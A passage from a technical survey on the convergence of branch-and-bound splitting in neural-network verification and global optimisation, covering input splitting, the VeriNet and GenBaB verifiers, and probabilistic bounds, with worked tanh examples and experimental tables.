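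This argument allows arbitrarily large multipliers, but a program may limit their size. For example, the minimum of x subject to x² ≤ 0 is 0, but this problem fails the constraint qualification because no point satisfies x² < 0. On [−1, 1], a multiplier s ≥ 1/2 gives the bound −1/(4s), which approaches 0 as s grows but never reaches it. A program that limits s to 100 is left with an error of 0.0025 that splitting other variables cannot remove.

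### When the multipliers are not optimal

Kannan and Barton compare full-space algorithms, which may split every variable, with reduced-space algorithms, which split only y. They show that both can converge, but that the reduced-space versions need stronger assumptions.

In the full space, bounds from convex relaxations converge if the functions are Lipschitz (their slopes are bounded) and the relaxation gaps shrink at least in proportion to the width of the node. Dual bounds converge even if the program stops improving the multipliers after a fixed number of steps, provided the multipliers stay bounded. The program must also use suitable interval bounds to detect infeasible nodes and to set the multiplier to zero for any inequality that holds strictly throughout the node.

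When only y is split, Epperly and Pistikopoulos's bounds converge at a feasible y if the functions are Lipschitz, the relaxation gaps shrink at least in proportion to the width of y's box, and the convex problem that remains when y is fixed has no duality gap. Kannan and Barton prove that the dual bound converges at a uniform rate if the optimal multipliers are also bounded over all feasible y and the constraints' slopes in x vary in a controlled way with y.

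Poor multipliers weaken the bounds more in the reduced space. In the example with −xy and x + y ≤ 1, suppose the interval for y shrinks to 0.5 while x stays in [−1, 1]. A multiplier fixed at 0 removes the constraint from the bound, which then converges to −0.5, at x = 1. With the multiplier 0.5, the bound converges to the true minimum, −0.25. If the algorithm also splits x, the bounds on nodes that shrink to (0.5, 0.5) converge to −0.25 even with the multiplier 0.

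An algorithm can also leave a nonconvex variable unsplit, but it then has to handle the nonconvexity another way. *MUSE-BB*, by Langiu, Dahmen and colleagues, discusses two-stage planning problems, in which some decisions are made now and others are made once an uncertain future is known. Several algorithms for these problems split only the first-stage variables. *MUSE-BB* points out that if the second stage is nonconvex, such an algorithm must at least occasionally solve its lower-bounding subproblems to global optimality to guarantee convergence. In the x² − y² example, this would give the exact bound 0 on every interval for x, even with y left at [−1, 1]. But solving a nonconvex subproblem globally usually requires another branch-and-bound search inside the node, so the algorithm still splits the second-stage variables, but in a separate tree. *MUSE-BB* avoids this nested search by splitting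 the variables of both stages in a single tree.

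## 2018–2025: splitting the input box of a smooth network

A network's inputs determine every value inside it, so a verifier can split only the inputs and compute the hidden neurons' intervals from the input intervals. The search then has as many dimensions as the network has inputs, regardless of how many neurons the network contains. For sigmoid and tanh networks, input splitting satisfies every hypothesis of Horst and Tuy's theorem.

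### Why the bounds converge

Let w be the length of the longest edge of a sub-box. In interval arithmetic, the width of a pre-activation's interval is the sum of the widths of the incoming intervals, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. In the first layer this is at most aw, where a is the largest sum of absolute weights at any neuron in the layer. The slope is at most 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid, so the neuron's output interval is at most aw wide for tanh and aw/4 for the sigmoid. Repeating this for each layer gives an interval for f at most Lw wide, where L is the product of the layers' factors and depends only on the weights.

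This interval contains every value of f on the sub-box, so the lower bound is at most Lw below the true minimum there. If the sub-boxes shrink to a point x̄, the lower bounds converge to f(x̄), so the bounding is strongly consistent. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) gives the same argument for ReLU, whose slope is also at most 1. Cutting each input interval into N equal parts divides the error bound by N.

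In the running example, f(x) = tanh(tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1)), the first layer has a = 1 and the second has a = 2, so L = 2. As shown earlier, one bisection at x = 0 raises the lower bound on f from 0 to about 0.642 in both halves, which proves f > 0.6. The table gives the intervals used to compute these bounds.

| | x in [−1, 1] | x in [−1, 0] | x in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = x + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [1, 2] |
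| q = x − 1 | [−2, 0] | [−2, −1] | [−1, 0] |
| tanh p | [0, 0.964] | [0, 0.762] | [0.762, 0.964] |
| tanh q | [−0.964, 0] | [−0.964, −0.762] | [−0.762, 0] |
| v = tanh p − tanh q | [0, 1.928] | [0.762, 1.726] | [0.762, 1.726] |
| f = tanh v | [0, 0.959] | [0.642, 0.939] | [0.642, 0.939] |

Bound propagation with straight lines converges too. Each line touches the tanh curve somewhere in the neuron's interval, and the slopes of the line and the curve both lie between 0 and 1, so the gap between them is at most the width of the interval. At any input, the propagated lower bound is below f by a weighted sum of these gaps, and the weights stay bounded because the slopes do. The error therefore vanishes as the sub-box shrinks. For the chords and tangents described earlier, the gap is at most 0.39 times the square of the interval's width, so halving the sides of a small box reduces the guaranteed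 error to about a quarter instead of a half. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) reports a similar effect in an input-splitting algorithm, where first-order bounds eventually become tighter than zeroth-order ones and speed up the end of the search.

Both arguments require the verifier to recompute the intervals of all hidden neurons on every sub-box. If it freezes these intermediate bounds, the intervals keep their original widths however small the sub-box becomes, so neither argument applies and the search can stall.

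The remaining conditions are easy to meet. Every sub-box contains only permitted inputs, so there are no empty nodes to detect, and running the network on any of these inputs gives an upper bound on the minimum. In the running example, the property f > 0.8 is false. On [0.75, 1], the interval for f reaches up to 0.836, so interval arithmetic alone does not prove a violation there, but the midpoint x = 0.875 gives f ≈ 0.793, which is a counterexample.

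Longest-edge bisection is exhaustive, so the earlier guarantees about when a verifier must stop apply to sigmoid and tanh networks.

### Choosing which input to cut

Longest-edge bisection ignores the function, so it may waste cuts on inputs that hardly affect the output. But a rule that looks only at the immediate improvement in the bound can stall. Suppose the property is

min(f(x₁), f(x₂)) + 0.1x₃ > 0.6,

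where f is the running example, x₁ and x₂ are in [−1, 1], and x₃ is in [0, 1]. The true minimum is 0.746. The verifier tries each cut and chooses the one that gives the highest lower bound in either child. Cutting x₁ alone leaves the bound on the minimum at 0, because the bound on f(x₂) is still 0, and the same is true of x₂. Cutting x₃ always raises the bound slightly in one child, so the verifier cuts x₃ forever. The lower bound never exceeds 0.1 on any node.

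Csendes and Ratz (1997), in *Subdivision Direction Selection in Interval Methods for Global Optimization*, determined which rules avoid this. They studied an algorithm that always bisects the box with the smallest lower bound, and compared four rules for choosing which coordinate to split. Rule A is longest-edge bisection. Rules B and C also use an interval containing the partial derivative for each coordinate, and Rule D uses the relative width of the coordinate's interval.

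*On the Selection of Subdivision Directions in Interval Branch-and-Bound Methods* (Ratz and Csendes, 1995) uses the function x₁x₂x₃, with x₁ in [0, 1], x₂ in [−10, 20] and x₃ in [1000, 2000], to show how the rules differ.

| Rule | Score of a coordinate | Coordinate cut | Lower bounds of the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | its width | x₃ | −15,000 and −20,000 |
| B | its width times the width of the derivative's interval | x₁ | −10,000 and −20,000 |
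| C | its width times the derivative's largest absolute value | x₂ | −20,000 and 0 |
| D | its width divided by its smallest absolute value, or just its width if the interval contains 0 | x₂ | −20,000 and 0 |

If the algorithm has already found a point with the value −10,000, it can discard one half after cutting x₂ but neither half after cutting x₁ or x₃.

Csendes and Ratz call a rule *balanced* if, along every infinite nested sequence of boxes that the algorithm selects, it cuts each coordinate of positive width infinitely often. They prove that the widths of the selected boxes tend to zero if and only if the rule is balanced. If the rule is balanced, it halves every edge infinitely often along such a sequence, so the widths in the sequence tend to zero. There can't then be infinitely many selected boxes wider than some δ > 0, because their ancestors would also be wider than δ and the tree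 would contain an infinite nested sequence of such boxes. Conversely, an edge that the rule cuts only finitely often keeps a positive length. The condition doesn't limit the number of cuts between two cuts of the same coordinate, so it guarantees convergence but not a rate.

Rules A and D are balanced. Rules B and C need not be, as the function x₁²x₂⁴ on [0, 1]² shows. When x₂ is in [0, h], both rules give x₁ the score 2h⁴ and x₂ the score 4h⁴, so they always cut x₂. The boxes shrink to the segment x₂ = 0, but the bounds still converge because the function equals its minimum, 0, everywhere on that segment. Csendes and Ratz prove that the two rules can stop cutting a coordinate only in cases like this, where the bounds still converge.

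That proof relies on a monotonicity test, which discards a box if some partial derivative cannot be zero there. Without the test, Rule B can fail. For x₁ + x₂² on [0, 1]², the derivative with respect to x₁ is always 1, so its interval has width 0 and Rule B never splits x₁. The boxes shrink to a segment on which the function runs from 0 to 1, and the upper and lower bounds from interval arithmetic remain 1 apart.

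A verifier can't use the test unchanged, because Csendes and Ratz assume that the gradient is zero at some minimiser, whereas the minimum over an input box often lies on its boundary. In the running example, f is strictly decreasing on [0.5, 1], so the test would discard that interval together with the minimiser x = 1. It would also discard [−1, −0.5]. Since f is at least 0.878 on the rest of the box, the verifier would wrongly conclude that f > 0.8 everywhere. A valid version of the test keeps the endpoint where f is smallest, which is x = 1 for [0.5, 1], and discards the rest of the interval.

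Csendes and Ratz ran the four rules on 39 test problems. Rule A took 19,027 seconds in total, Rule B 1,958, Rule C 1,684 and Rule D 213,183. Most of the saving from B and C comes from one parameter-estimation problem, which took 18,343 seconds with A and 1,080 with C. On the other 38 problems together, B and C took about 15% and 12% less time than A.

### Bounding a probability

Some properties concern how often a network behaves well rather than whether it always does. A fairness requirement, for example, may compare the probabilities that a hiring network accepts applicants from two groups. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) splits the input box to bound the probability that g(x) ≥ 0, where x is a random input and g(x) is computed from the network's output.

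Their algorithm marks a box as satisfied if the lower bound on g is at least 0, and as violated if the upper bound is below 0. It splits the other boxes. The total probability of the satisfied boxes is a lower bound on the answer, and 1 minus the total probability of the violated boxes is an upper bound.

Suppose x is uniform on [−1, 1] in the running example and we want the probability that f(x) ≥ 0.8. The exact probability is about 0.852. If the algorithm bounds f by interval arithmetic and halves every undecided interval, it finds the following bounds on this probability.

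| Width of the smallest intervals | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 1/16 | 0.813 | 0.875 |
| 1/32 | 0.844 | 0.875 |
| 1/64 | 0.844 | 0.859 |

Boetius and colleagues prove that the two bounds converge to the true probability under three conditions:

1. The difference between the upper and lower bounds on g tends to zero as the box shrinks to a point.
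2. The splitting rule eventually shortens every edge.
3. The algorithm eventually selects every open box that has positive probability.

They also assume that g(x) = 0 has probability zero. In the example, this means that f equals 0.8 exactly with probability zero.

The proof can start from a single input x with g(x) > 0. As long as x lies in an undecided box of positive probability, the algorithm eventually splits that box. If this continued forever, the boxes containing x would shrink to x, and the lower bounds on g over these boxes would converge to g(x). One of the bounds would then be positive, and the algorithm would mark that box as satisfied. Inputs with g(x) < 0 likewise end up in violated boxes. Apart from a set of probability zero, every input is therefore decided after finitely many steps, so the probability of the undecided boxes tends to zero.

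The selection condition is stronger than in Horst and Tuy's theorem, because every part of the input box contributes to a probability, while a minimum depends only on the lowest part. Selecting the most probable boxes first satisfies the condition, since repeated splitting makes the boxes ahead of a waiting box less and less probable. If a fairness requirement combines several probabilities, for example in a ratio, the algorithm applies interval arithmetic to their bounds. It reaches an answer unless the requirement holds with exact equality.

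The published splitting condition is slightly too weak for the proof. It requires only that, for each edge of a box, some descendant has a shorter one, but the proof relies on the edges shrinking along every nested sequence of undecided boxes. Longest-edge bisection meets this stronger condition, so the theorem holds for it.

It also holds for a mixed rule that Boetius and colleagues propose. This rule usually chooses the cut that seems to improve the bounds most, but it cuts the longest edge at every k-th level of the tree. Every nested sequence of boxes therefore includes these longest-edge cuts, and with n inputs, every edge is at most half the original longest edge after kn splits. The main experiments used the rule without the longest-edge cuts, a version the theorem does not cover, but Boetius and colleagues report that the mixed rule performs comparably.

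To bound g, they use CROWN, which propagates linear bounds backwards from the output. They prove that CROWN converges for ReLU networks when the algorithm computes the intermediate bounds for each box. They note that similar arguments work for other activation functions, and the argument above covers tanh. CROWN's bounds are not always monotone. For a single ReLU, its lower bound is 0 on [−3, 2] but −1 on the smaller interval [−1, 2]. The proof therefore uses looser interval bounds that are monotone and converge, and shows that CROWN's bounds always lie inside them.

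### Inputs only or every variable

*Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded* (Schweidtmann and Mitsos, 2018) compares two ways to optimise tanh networks that stand in for chemical and industrial processes. The full-space version treats each neuron's values as extra variables linked by equality constraints. The inputs-only version splits only the input box, bisecting its longest edge, and passes convex and concave bounds through the network.

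They also ran BARON, a general-purpose solver that works in the full space. BARON did not support tanh, so they rewrote tanh with exponentials in four equivalent ways. The table gives BARON's best time, and each run had a limit of 100,000 seconds.

| Problem | Variables, inputs only | Variables, full space | Inputs only | Full space, same solver | Full space, BARON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test function | 2 | 101 | 0.44 s | 84 s | 21 s |
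| Fermentation | 3 | 13 | 0.11 s | 0.59 s | 0.44 s |
| Two compressors | 1 | 97 | 0.23 s | unsolved | 25 s |
| Cumene plant | 5 | 794 | unsolved | not run | unsolved |

The inputs-only version was faster on every problem that any solver finished, though its tree was not always smaller. On the test function, it needed 207 iterations, while the full-space version finished in a single iteration that took 84 seconds. On the compressor problem, the inputs-only version needed 81 iterations, while the full-space version was still far from an answer after 846,124.

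The relaxation of tanh mattered at least as much as the choice of variables. The inputs-only version solved the fermentation problem in 57 iterations with the tightest convex and concave bounds on tanh, but took 49 million iterations and almost four hours with one of the rewritten formulas for tanh. The method optimised networks with one hidden layer of up to 700 neurons in under 10 seconds, but with 20 neurons per layer, its time grew roughly exponentially as the number of layers rose from one to six. This may be because each extra layer multiplies the constant L by another factor.

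These timings are now mainly of historical interest, because the solvers ran on a single processor thread and handled hidden variables through general constraints instead of the bound propagation that current verifiers use. Later work on input splitting has focused on better bounds and new kinds of question. *ReachLipBnB* (2022) uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the output can change, to find the minimum to any chosen accuracy for networks with arbitrary activation functions. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then divides the input space with regression trees. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits pre-activations instead, but its completeness proof covers only ReLU networks. Boetius and colleagues point out that splitting pre-activations divides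 the input space into regions that are not boxes, whose probabilities take a lot of computation.

### The cost of many inputs

If the original box has edges of length W and the property holds with margin m, halving each input interval k times is enough to prove it, where 2ᵏ is greater than LW/m. This produces at most 2^(kn) boxes for n inputs. With k = 5 and ten inputs, that is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

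The tighter linear bounds reduce the number of halvings, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, n. A verifier that can process a million boxes can halve only about 20 inputs, once each, across the whole input box. For an image with thousands of pixels, input splitting can succeed only if the bounds are already nearly tight or a few inputs account for most of the error.

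The experiments above all used few inputs. Boetius and colleagues tested their algorithm on census data with one to eight input variables, which allow from two to 2.4 billion combinations of values. It solved each problem with up to seven variables in less than 30 minutes, but did not finish the eight-variable problem within an hour. With four variables, the size of the network made little difference, even with 10,000 neurons. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, it bounded the probabilities of the possible outputs in 21 seconds on average, compared with the 33 minutes reported for an earlier method.

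The alternative is to split activations. According to *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), this can make the bounds more precise for tanh and sigmoid networks but cannot give complete verification.

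## 2020–2026: splitting hidden-neuron intervals

Early verifiers for sigmoid and tanh networks mostly enclosed each neuron's activation function between one pair of lines and computed one bound. If that bound was too low, they had no way to improve it. VeriNet split the neurons' intervals to get better bounds in 2020, as did an extension of the Marabou verifier in 2022 and GenBaB in 2024. The three methods differ in how they choose the neuron and the cutting point, and in how much they recompute after a split. None comes with a proof that it finishes on smooth networks.

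### VeriNet

VeriNet began as Patrick Henriksen's master's thesis at Imperial College London, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2019). Henriksen and Lomuscio published the method under the same title in 2020.

For each neuron, VeriNet computes a single linear function of the input that gives the neuron's pre-activation if every earlier neuron lies on its lower line. For each earlier neuron, it also stores an error, the largest change in this pre-activation that moving that earlier neuron to its upper line could cause. Adding all the negative errors to the linear function gives a lower bound, and adding all the positive ones gives an upper bound.

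The running example, f(x) = tanh(tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1)) on [−1, 1], shows how this guides the search. Suppose the property is f > 0.7. Since tanh is increasing, this is the same as v > 0.867, where v = tanh p − tanh q. With both neurons on their lower lines, v would be 0.062x + 1.244. The two lines for each neuron are at most 0.342 apart, so moving q to its upper line can lower v by up to 0.342, while moving p to its upper line can only raise it. So v ≥ 0.062x + 0.902. At x = −1 this bound is 0.840, which is below 0.867, so it does not prove the property.

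A linear-programming solver then looks for an input at which the bound permits a violation, such as x = −1. VeriNet runs the network on that input and finds that f is 0.746, so the violation is not real. It then uses gradient descent from the same input to search for a real counterexample nearby, and splits a neuron if it finds none.

VeriNet splits the neuron with the highest impact score. In a classifier, the score adds how far a neuron's error lowers the correct label's bound to how far it raises the bounds of the rival labels. VeriNet counts the first amount once for each rival it has not yet ruled out, because raising the correct label's bound helps rule out all of them. In the example, q scores 0.342 and p scores 0, so VeriNet splits q.

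It cuts where the neuron's output is halfway between its values at the two ends of the interval. For q in [−2, 0], the outputs at the ends are −0.964 and 0, so the cut is at q = −0.526, where tanh q is −0.482. After the split, v is at least 0.887 in the child with q in [−2, −0.526] and at least 0.955 in the other. Both bounds exceed 0.867, which completes the proof.

VeriNet uses each split constraint to recompute the split neuron's bounding lines on the shorter interval and to constrain the network's input in the linear program. In this example, q ≤ −0.526 becomes x ≤ 0.474. In deeper layers, a neuron's pre-activation is not a linear function of the input, so VeriNet requires only that the neuron's lower bound be at most the cut value in the lower child and that its upper bound be at least the cut value in the upper child. These constraints keep every input that belongs to the child but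 may also admit others.

After a split, VeriNet also recomputes the bounds in later layers. It does not recompute those in the split neuron's own layer or earlier layers, so p keeps the interval [0, 2] in both children above. This saves a lot of time on large networks. Henriksen found that computing the first bound on a ReLU network with more than 55,000 neurons usually took over a minute. At that rate, a process could bound at most 60 nodes in an hour, but each process bounded nearly 6,000 because most splits were in late layers.

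The thesis also explains why VeriNet splits neurons instead of inputs. In Henriksen's experiments, splitting neurons in small layers was more efficient than splitting them in large ones, and an image classifier's input is often its largest layer. Input splitting becomes more attractive when the property requires every pixel to change by the same amount, as in a brightness change, because a verifier can then split all the pixel intervals at once.

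Henriksen points out two weaknesses in the impact score. It underrates early neurons because it leaves out how splitting them improves the lines of later ones, and it underrates late neurons because it doesn't account for their splits taking less computation. These errors may partly cancel out. A later version of VeriNet includes the effect on later neurons.

On sigmoid and tanh networks with 3,000 hidden neurons, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, VeriNet proved many more properties than DeepPoly, which propagates bounds without splitting. Much of the gain came from better lines for bounding the activation functions. With each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.03, VeriNet without splitting proved 95 of 97 sigmoid cases using its own lines, but only 23 using lines from earlier work. Its upper line minimizes the area between the line and the curve. Where the curve is concave, this line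 is the tangent at the midpoint of the interval. The area under a line is the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint, and a valid upper line cannot be lower there than the curve, which the tangent touches.

Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that VeriNet is complete for ReLU networks, using the counting argument described earlier. For sigmoid and tanh networks, they prove only that it is sound, meaning that a property it reports as proved is true. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) and *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) both call VeriNet complete without limiting that claim to ReLU networks, although they list sigmoid and tanh among the functions it supports.

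### Bending the bound at a false counterexample

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), Wu, Tagomori and colleagues set out to verify image classifiers against changes such as fog or blur, which are hard to describe with a formula. They trained a second network to produce the changed images and connected its output to the classifier. The second network ends in a layer of sigmoid neurons, one for each pixel value, so it has 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

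Their method first bounds each sigmoid with two straight lines and uses the Marabou verifier to search for a counterexample to the relaxed problem. Marabou returns a value for every variable in the network. If each neuron's output equals the sigmoid of its pre-activation, the counterexample is real. Otherwise, the method adds a tighter bound to neurons whose output is wrong, so that Marabou cannot return the same values again.

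The new bound consists of two line segments that meet on the curve, at the pre-activation value in the false counterexample. For a tanh neuron on [0, 2], suppose Marabou returns the pre-activation 1 and the output 0.6. The original lower bound, the chord, allows this point because the chord's height at 1 is 0.482. The new lower bound runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0.762) and then to (2, 0.964), so it excludes the output 0.6. Marabou may then have to handle pre-activations below and above 1 separately, which amounts to splitting the interval there. If the false output were above the curve, the tangent at 1 would exclude it without a split.

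The cut falls at the relaxation's solution, as in Falk and Soland's largest-gap rule. But instead of choosing the neuron with the largest gap, the method goes through the neurons with wrong outputs and adds at most 30 bounds in the first round, 60 in the second, and so on. Adding more bounds per round reduces the number of rounds but makes each one take Marabou longer.

Adding the detail only where a false counterexample shows it is needed worked better than adding it everywhere at the start. For one MNIST experiment that sheared the images, the table gives the average size of the largest shear that each version could verify.

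| Method | Largest verified change |
|---|---|
| Straight lines, no search | 0.104 |
| Straight lines, with Marabou's search over the ReLU neurons | 0.139 |
| Two-segment bounds on every sigmoid from the start | 0.137 |
| Three-segment bounds on every sigmoid from the start | 0.137 |
| Two-segment bounds added at false counterexamples | 0.157 |

The last version needed an average of 1.5 rounds of new bounds. In these experiments the changed image depends on only eight numbers, so a verifier could also split those eight inputs, and it would be guaranteed to converge if it recomputed the bounds. Wu and colleagues do not compare the two approaches.

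They describe their method as guaranteeing progress and prove that each round excludes the current false counterexample without excluding any true behaviour of the network. This is weaker than completeness. A sigmoid's interval contains infinitely many points at which a bound could bend, so the method could keep excluding false counterexamples forever.

Wu and colleagues also say that existing solvers for sigmoid networks, including VeriNet, relax each neuron once and cannot refine the result. This is not true of VeriNet, but it was true of the 2021 competition version of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that includes Wang and colleagues' method for ReLU. On 35 sigmoid problems from that year's competition, α,β-CROWN proved 29, VeriNet 20, and a combination of α,β-CROWN with the new method 30. α,β-CROWN never used the full five minutes allowed per problem, because it had no further steps to run after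 an inconclusive first analysis.

### GenBaB

GenBaB, by Shi and colleagues, adds splitting of smooth neurons to α,β-CROWN. It also handles other nonlinear functions, such as sine and the product of two variables. It first bounds the whole problem by linear bound propagation and starts splitting only if that fails.

#### Which neuron to split

Bounding both children of every possible split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates the bounds instead. For each candidate neuron, with pre-activation z, it does the following for each child:

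1. It redraws the lines for the neuron's activation on the child's shorter interval.
2. It propagates the output's bound back as far as z, reusing stored results from the layers after it. This gives an inequality of the form f ≥ Az + c.
3. It replaces z by a linear function of the network's input that it saved during the initial bounding. If A is positive it uses the saved lower bound on z, and if A is negative the upper bound.
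4. It minimises the resulting linear function over the input box.

The third step goes from z directly to the input, skipping the layers in between. BaBSR, an older rule for ReLU networks, saves time by stopping near the split neuron and dropping the remaining linear terms. GenBaB keeps those terms, so its estimates should be more accurate.

#### Where to cut

Before verification, GenBaB computes a table of cutting points for each activation function. For each interval with endpoints between −5 and 5, in steps of 0.01, it tries many cutting points and records the one that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines of the two children. During the search it looks up the closest interval in the table, and if that gives no valid point, it cuts at the midpoint. Computing the table takes 49 seconds for the sigmoid and 55 for tanh, and is necessary only once per model.

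For tanh on [0, 2], with chords below the curve and midpoint tangents above it, the areas are as follows.

| Cutting point | How chosen | Total area between the lines |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 0.559 |
| 0.526 | VeriNet's rule, halfway between the outputs | 0.198 |
| 1 | midpoint of the interval | 0.124 |
| 0.90 | smallest total area | 0.118 |

The optimised point is only slightly better than the midpoint. VeriNet's rule leaves considerably more area than either, because it splits the interval where the curve is steep and leaves a long piece on the flat side.

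#### Bounding the children

After a split, GenBaB changes only the split neuron's pre-activation interval. This makes each node much faster to process, but the bounding lines in later layers stay as loose as they were at the start.

In the running example, suppose the verifier computes the interval for v by interval arithmetic and then splits q at −1. In the child with q in [−2, −1], keeping the frozen interval leaves the lower bound on f at its root value of 0.479. Recomputing the interval for v would give [0.762, 1.928], and the new chord would give f ≥ 0.697, which is enough to prove f > 0.6 in that child.

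GenBaB adds the split constraints to the bound with multipliers, as Wang and colleagues do for ReLU. For the child with z ≤ s, it adds β(z − s) to f, where β ≥ 0 is the multiplier. For the child with z ≥ s, it adds β(s − z).

For example, suppose bound propagation gives f ≥ 0.3 + 0.2x for x in [−1, 1], and the split constraint is x ≥ 0. Without the constraint, the lower bound is 0.1, at x = −1, which is outside the child. Adding −βx with β = 0.2 cancels the slope and raises the bound to 0.3. If z is in a deeper layer, the verifier propagates the extra term back to the input through the same lines as the rest of f. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust β to improve the bound and stop at any time.

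Shi and colleagues do not claim anywhere in the main text or appendices that the search must end or that its bounds converge.

### What splitting added in the experiments

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on eight MNIST networks from earlier work, using the first 100 test images and a 300-second limit on splitting. In the table, 6×100 means six layers of 100 neurons each. The last column gives an upper limit on what any correct verifier could prove, because it leaves out images for which a gradient-based attack found a counterexample.

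| Network | ε | VeriNet | Wu and colleagues | α,β-CROWN, no splitting | GenBaB | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 0.015 | 65 | 65 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 0.012 | 81 | 75 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid 9×100 | 0.015 | 56 | 96 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 0.014 | – | 63 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 0.006 | 31 | – | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh 6×200 | 0.002 | 30 | – | 72 | 78 | 97 |
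| Tanh 9×100 | 0.006 | 16 | – | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Tanh, convolutional | 0.005 | – | – | 69 | 75 | 98 |

Splitting helped on six of the eight networks but verified no additional images on sigmoid 9×100 or tanh 6×100. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds on the remaining images were too loose, possibly because these networks had not been trained to be robust.

Wu and colleagues report 96 verified images for sigmoid 9×100, but the attack found counterexamples for all but 92. If both groups used the same images, at least four of the 96 proofs must be wrong. Shi and colleagues flag the result as not fully valid.

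For CIFAR-10, the GenBaB experiments used new networks trained to resist attacks and allowed each pixel to change by 1/255. They left out images that basic bound propagation could already verify and images on which the attack succeeded, and kept up to 100 of the rest for each network. They also tested simpler versions of GenBaB to see which parts mattered. The plain version uses an adapted BaBSR rule to choose neurons and always splits their intervals at the midpoint.

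| Network | No splitting | Plain splitting | With GenBaB's estimates | With estimates and cutting table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Over the six networks, the full method proved 98 more cases than bounding without splitting. Plain splitting accounted for 23 of these, the better choice of neurons for 71, and the cutting table for 4. The table's small contribution is consistent with the small difference in area between the midpoint and the optimised cut for tanh. The table helped more on networks with other activation functions. With GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, it raised the number of cases proved on the 4×100 network from 74 to 82.

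Splitting also helped when the permitted changes were larger. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, it raised the number of proofs from 16 to 37 on a sigmoid 4×100 network and from 11 to 19 on the tanh version. On a benchmark about operating power grids, which combines a network with sines, sigmoids and products, the attack refuted one of the 23 properties and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without splitting, α,β-CROWN proved 16.

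### Later verifiers

GenBaB became part of α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2023 and 2024. Splitting smooth neurons has still remained less common than splitting ReLU neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) reports that case splitting is typically used for piecewise-linear neurons but has also worked for general activation functions. In the scheme it describes, the verifier tightens the neurons' bounds after each split, whereas GenBaB keeps them fixed.

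Akinwande and colleagues define a node by a subset of the input box and a set of fixed activation patterns, so one tree can contain both input splits and neuron splits. A pattern fixes whether a ReLU neuron's input is above or below zero, so the definition would need intervals instead for tanh neurons. Other work from 2026, such as LeCates and Wu's bound propagator and the adjustable lines of Kern and colleagues, improves the bounds on smooth neurons rather than how a verifier splits them.

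### What a timeout leaves open

On the sigmoid 9×100 network, GenBaB proves the property for 62 images, and the upper bound is 92. The property may be false for some of the remaining 30, since an attack can miss a counterexample. For others it may be true, but the search needed more time or stalled. In all three cases, GenBaB reaches the time limit with unsettled nodes left.

Raising the time limit shows that a search terminates only if the search then finishes. Otherwise, the tree could still be finite but too large to explore in that time. Shi and colleagues plot the number of proofs against running time, and GenBaB keeps proving more cases as the limit increases. The searches that finished late were therefore just slow, but the plot doesn't show which of the unfinished ones would ever end.

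Watching the lower bounds doesn't show whether the search will end, either. For example, suppose a verifier has to prove that 30 copies of the running example, each with its own input, all stay above 0.6. It bounds each copy by interval arithmetic and bisects the longest edge. The lower bound on a copy is 0 until the verifier cuts that copy's input, and 0.642 afterwards. The verifier can prune a node only after cutting all 30 inputs, which produces 2^30 nodes, or about a billion. At 10,000 nodes per second this takes more than a day, and the smallest lower bound stays at 0 until the proof succeeds. The smallest lower bound also stayed at 0 in the earlier example where the verifier only halved an input that f ignores, but that search would never have ended.

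A rising lower bound can be just as misleading. In the earlier example with x − 1.2x², where each cut removed a smaller piece from one end of the interval, the bound rose after every cut but never came close to the true minimum. To tell a slow search from a stalled one, we need a proof about how the splitting rule affects the bounds.

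## Whether hidden-neuron splitting satisfies the convergence conditions

Hidden-neuron splitting converges if the verifier keeps splitting every neuron and computes each lower bound with a linear program that includes all the split constraints. The proof applies Horst and Tuy's conditions to the pre-activations instead of the inputs, because a nested sequence of nodes can narrow every pre-activation to a single value while the set of inputs in the nodes stays large.

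No published theorem seems to address hidden-neuron splitting in sigmoid or tanh networks specifically. *BaB-prob* and Wang and colleagues both prove completeness only for ReLU. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* proves convergence only for input splitting, with bounds from interval arithmetic or from adding a quadratic term that makes the function convex. However, a more general theorem from optimisation applies, and there is also a short direct proof.

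### The linear program for a node

Let zⱼ be the pre-activation of neuron j and aⱼ its output. A node M gives each neuron an interval [lⱼ, uⱼ]. Its lower bound β(M) is the smallest value of f in a linear program whose variables are the inputs x, all the zⱼ and all the aⱼ, with these constraints:

- x lies in the input box.
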